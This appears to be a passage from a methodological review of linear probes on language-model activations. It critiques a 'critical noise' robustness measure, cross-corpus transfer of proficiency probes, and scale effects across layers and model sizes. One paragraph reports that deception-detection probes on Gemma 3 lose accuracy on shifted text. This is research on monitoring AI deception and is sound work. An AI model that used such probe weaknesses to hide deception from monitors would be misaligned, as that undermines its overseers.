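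Transfer can also obscure a trend that appears on familiar data. Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan (2026), in *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora*, trained probes to predict a language learner's proficiency from an essay, using 6,049 essays in seven languages from nine corpora. The familiar test held out a fifth of the pooled essays, and the transfer test held out one entire corpus at a time. Their score is quadratic weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, and penalises a prediction by the square of its distance from the correct level.

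Three of the models are Qwen3 embedding models, which turn a text into a single vector and differ mainly in size. The scores below are averages over five kinds of probe.

| Parameters | Familiar, best layer | New corpus, best layer | Familiar, average over layers | New corpus, average over layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 0.684 | 0.427 | 0.626 | 0.384 |
| 4 billion | 0.705 | 0.452 | 0.661 | 0.372 |
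| 8 billion | 0.712 | 0.453 | 0.643 | 0.352 |

The larger models lead on familiar data, but on a new corpus they have only a small lead at the best layer and fall behind in the average over layers, and the leading model changes from layer to layer. Most of the fall comes from the linear regression probes. Overfitting is a plausible cause, since the largest model's vectors have 4,096 entries and the familiar training set has only about 4,800 essays. For the other four kinds of probe, the average over layers on new corpora is about 0.38 at every model size, while on familiar data it rises with size from 0.63 to 0.67 and then stays there. On new corpora, these four benefit from size only at the best layer, where their average score is 0.42, 0.46 and 0.47 from the smallest model to the largest.

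Some of the loss in transfer may come from the labels. In one Portuguese corpus, an essay's level is the level of the course its writer attended. In one English corpus, 37 judges compared essays in pairs, and researchers converted the ranking into levels. Even a perfect measure of proficiency might not match both sets of labels, so the ceiling on this transfer test is unknown and probably well below 1.

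Deception probes are a more extreme case. Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, tested four sizes of Gemma 3. On clean data, AUROC was at least 0.998 at every size. On shifted text, it was 0.65 at 1 billion parameters, 0.76 at 4 billion, 0.61 at 12 billion and 0.49 at 27 billion. Training on more varied data restored it to about 0.98 at 4 and 27 billion, so the low scores did not mean that the larger model lacked the information. But the varied-data experiment on the 27-billion model used a different layer, where a probe trained without the varied data already scored about 0.92, so most of the recovery there probably came from the change of layer.

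### Noise added to the activations

Reblitz-Richardson's main proposal is to measure how much noise a probe can tolerate. On his 240 pairs with moral words, accuracy reaches about 95% by step 4,000 and stays there for the remaining 32,000 steps, so he wanted a measure that could still change during that period.

The procedure starts with a probe trained on clean activations. The researcher adds random noise with standard deviation σ to every entry of the test activations and scores the same probe again, then repeats this with more noise. The critical noise is

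σ* = the smallest σ in {0.1, 0.3, 1, 3, 10} at which accuracy falls below 0.6

Reblitz-Richardson sets the critical noise at 10 if accuracy never falls below 0.6. He computes it for each layer and averages the results. He calls a representation with low critical noise fragile.

The two-normal model shows what this measures. Let D be the distance between the class means along the probe's direction, and r the standard deviation within each class along that direction, both in the units of the activations. Noise adds to the spread, so

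accuracy = Φ(D / (2√(r² + σ²)))

In the next table, three models have a separation D/r of 4, and their activations differ only in scale.

| Model | D | Clean accuracy | Accuracy at σ = 3 | Accuracy at σ = 10 | Exact σ where accuracy is 0.6 | Critical noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 1.5 | 0.977 | 0.598 | 0.53 | 2.9 | 3 |
| Medium | 2 | 0.977 | 0.63 | 0.54 | 3.9 | 10 |
| Large | 8 | 0.977 | 0.87 | 0.65 | 15.7 | 10 |

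The classes are equally well separated in all three models, yet critical noise more than triples from the small model to the medium one, because a modest change in scale moved the crossing point past 3 and the next noise level on the list is 10. The large model tolerates four times as much noise as the medium one, but the cap hides the difference. Critical noise therefore has its own ceiling and threshold, although it was designed to get around both.

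When the classes are well separated, the exact crossing point is about twice D and hardly depends on the spread. If a larger model kept D the same and halved the spread, its separation would double from 4 to 8, but the crossing point would rise by less than 1%. Using critical noise to compare models can therefore hide a real improvement as well as suggest a false one.

For a linear probe, the expected accuracy under Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in each dimension can be calculated without adding any noise. It is the average of Φ(margin / (σ‖w‖)) over the test items, where ‖w‖ is the length of the probe's weight vector. The noise test therefore gives no information beyond the margins, whose sizes ordinary accuracy ignores.

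### The trend after accuracy levels off

Averaged over layers, critical noise on OLMo-2 1B rose to 18.3 at step 4,000 and then fell to 4.7 at step 36,000, while accuracy stayed near 0.95. These figures come from a longer list of noise levels, up to 100. Late layers tolerated nearly 15 times as much noise as early ones at step 10,000, and 7 times as much at the end.

Reblitz-Richardson found that activation scale produced most of both patterns. The root mean square (RMS) of the activations, a measure of their typical size, grows about eightfold from early to late layers, so the same noise is much larger relative to the activations in an early layer. He divided each layer's activations by their RMS, trained new probes and repeated the test. The ratio between late and early layers fell to about 2, and the average over layers rose only from 13.8 to 15.0 after step 4,000. On the compositional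 pairs, raw critical noise fell from 6.6 to 1.8 after accuracy levelled off, while normalised critical noise rose from 4.1 to 5.9.

The corrected results give little sign that the representation of moral words kept changing after accuracy saturated. Reblitz-Richardson still recommends raw critical noise for comparing checkpoints at a fixed layer, arguing that scale matters only when comparing layers. His own correction casts doubt on this, because dividing by each layer's scale could hardly have turned a fall of about three quarters into a flat line if that scale had stayed constant during training.

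### The fine-tuning comparison

The paper's other main evidence comes from fine-tuning, or further training on a small set of texts. Reblitz-Richardson started from the checkpoint at step 1,000 and fine-tuned the model separately on moral stories, repeated statements such as "Stealing is wrong", and ordinary text by Darwin.

| Fine-tuning text | Best-layer accuracy | Mean critical noise | Layers with reduced critical noise |
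|---|---|---|---|
| Moral stories | 0.74 | 7.4 | 6 of 16 |
| Repeated moral statements | 0.75 | 5.6 | 10 of 16 |
| Darwin | 0.75 | 6.9 | 7 of 16 |

Accuracy is almost the same in all three conditions, but critical noise is lowest after the repeated statements, which shows that the two measures can disagree. Because an accuracy of 0.75 is far from the ceiling, the comparison does not show that critical noise recovers differences hidden by saturation.

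The means also depend heavily on the list of noise levels. They exactly match the means that would result if every layer with reduced critical noise had a value of 3 and every other layer had 10. The mean for the stories, for example, would be (6 × 3 + 10 × 10) / 16 = 7.375. The difference between the stories and Darwin could then come from a single layer moving from one level to the next.

In a later analysis, Reblitz-Richardson calculated the exact crossing points from the margins and corrected for scale, since activations were about 10% smaller after the repeated statements. Those statements still gave the lowest value, 1.37, compared with 1.75 and 1.87 for the other texts. The correction removed about two thirds of the raw gap, and the 95% interval for the difference from the stories was 0.01 to 0.91. The effect may be real but small. Repeating the fine-tuning with several random seeds,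 which he leaves for future work, would show how much the effect varies between runs.

If a probe's clean accuracy is already below 0.6, its critical noise is automatically 0.1, so some of the early rise in critical noise during training only reflects accuracy passing 0.6. Low critical noise can come from a small distance between the classes, a signal concentrated in few directions, or a badly fitted probe, and one cannot tell which from the value alone. The results also cover only English text and OLMo models.

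### Critical noise between models of different sizes

Activation scale causes the same problem for comparisons between models as for comparisons between layers. Reblitz-Richardson also tested OLMo-3 7B, whose mean critical noise was 6.2 at the last checkpoint he used, compared with 4.7 for OLMo-2 1B at step 36,000. But the larger model's figure is capped at 10 and neither figure is corrected for scale, so they cannot show which model represents moral words more robustly.

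Dividing by the RMS may not be enough when models differ in width. Kumar lists 1,152 entries per activation for the smallest Gemma 3 model and 5,376 for the largest. After division, entries in both models have a typical size of 1, so the wider vector is longer by a factor of √(5,376/1,152), or about 2.2. If the difference between the classes accounts for the same share of the squared length in both models, critical noise is about 2.2 times higher in the larger one. A few extreme entries, such as those Li and Subramani found in a Qwen2.5 model, by contrast, raise the RMS, so dividing by it shrinks the other entries and makes the representation look fragile.

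Measuring the noise in units of the spread of the probe's scores within each class is safer, because rescaling the activations then doesn't affect the result. Under the two-normal model, separations of 4 and 5 correspond to critical noise of 7.8 and 9.8 in these units, whatever the probed model's width. But critical noise then gives the same information as the separation, which researchers can estimate from the clean test scores without adding noise.
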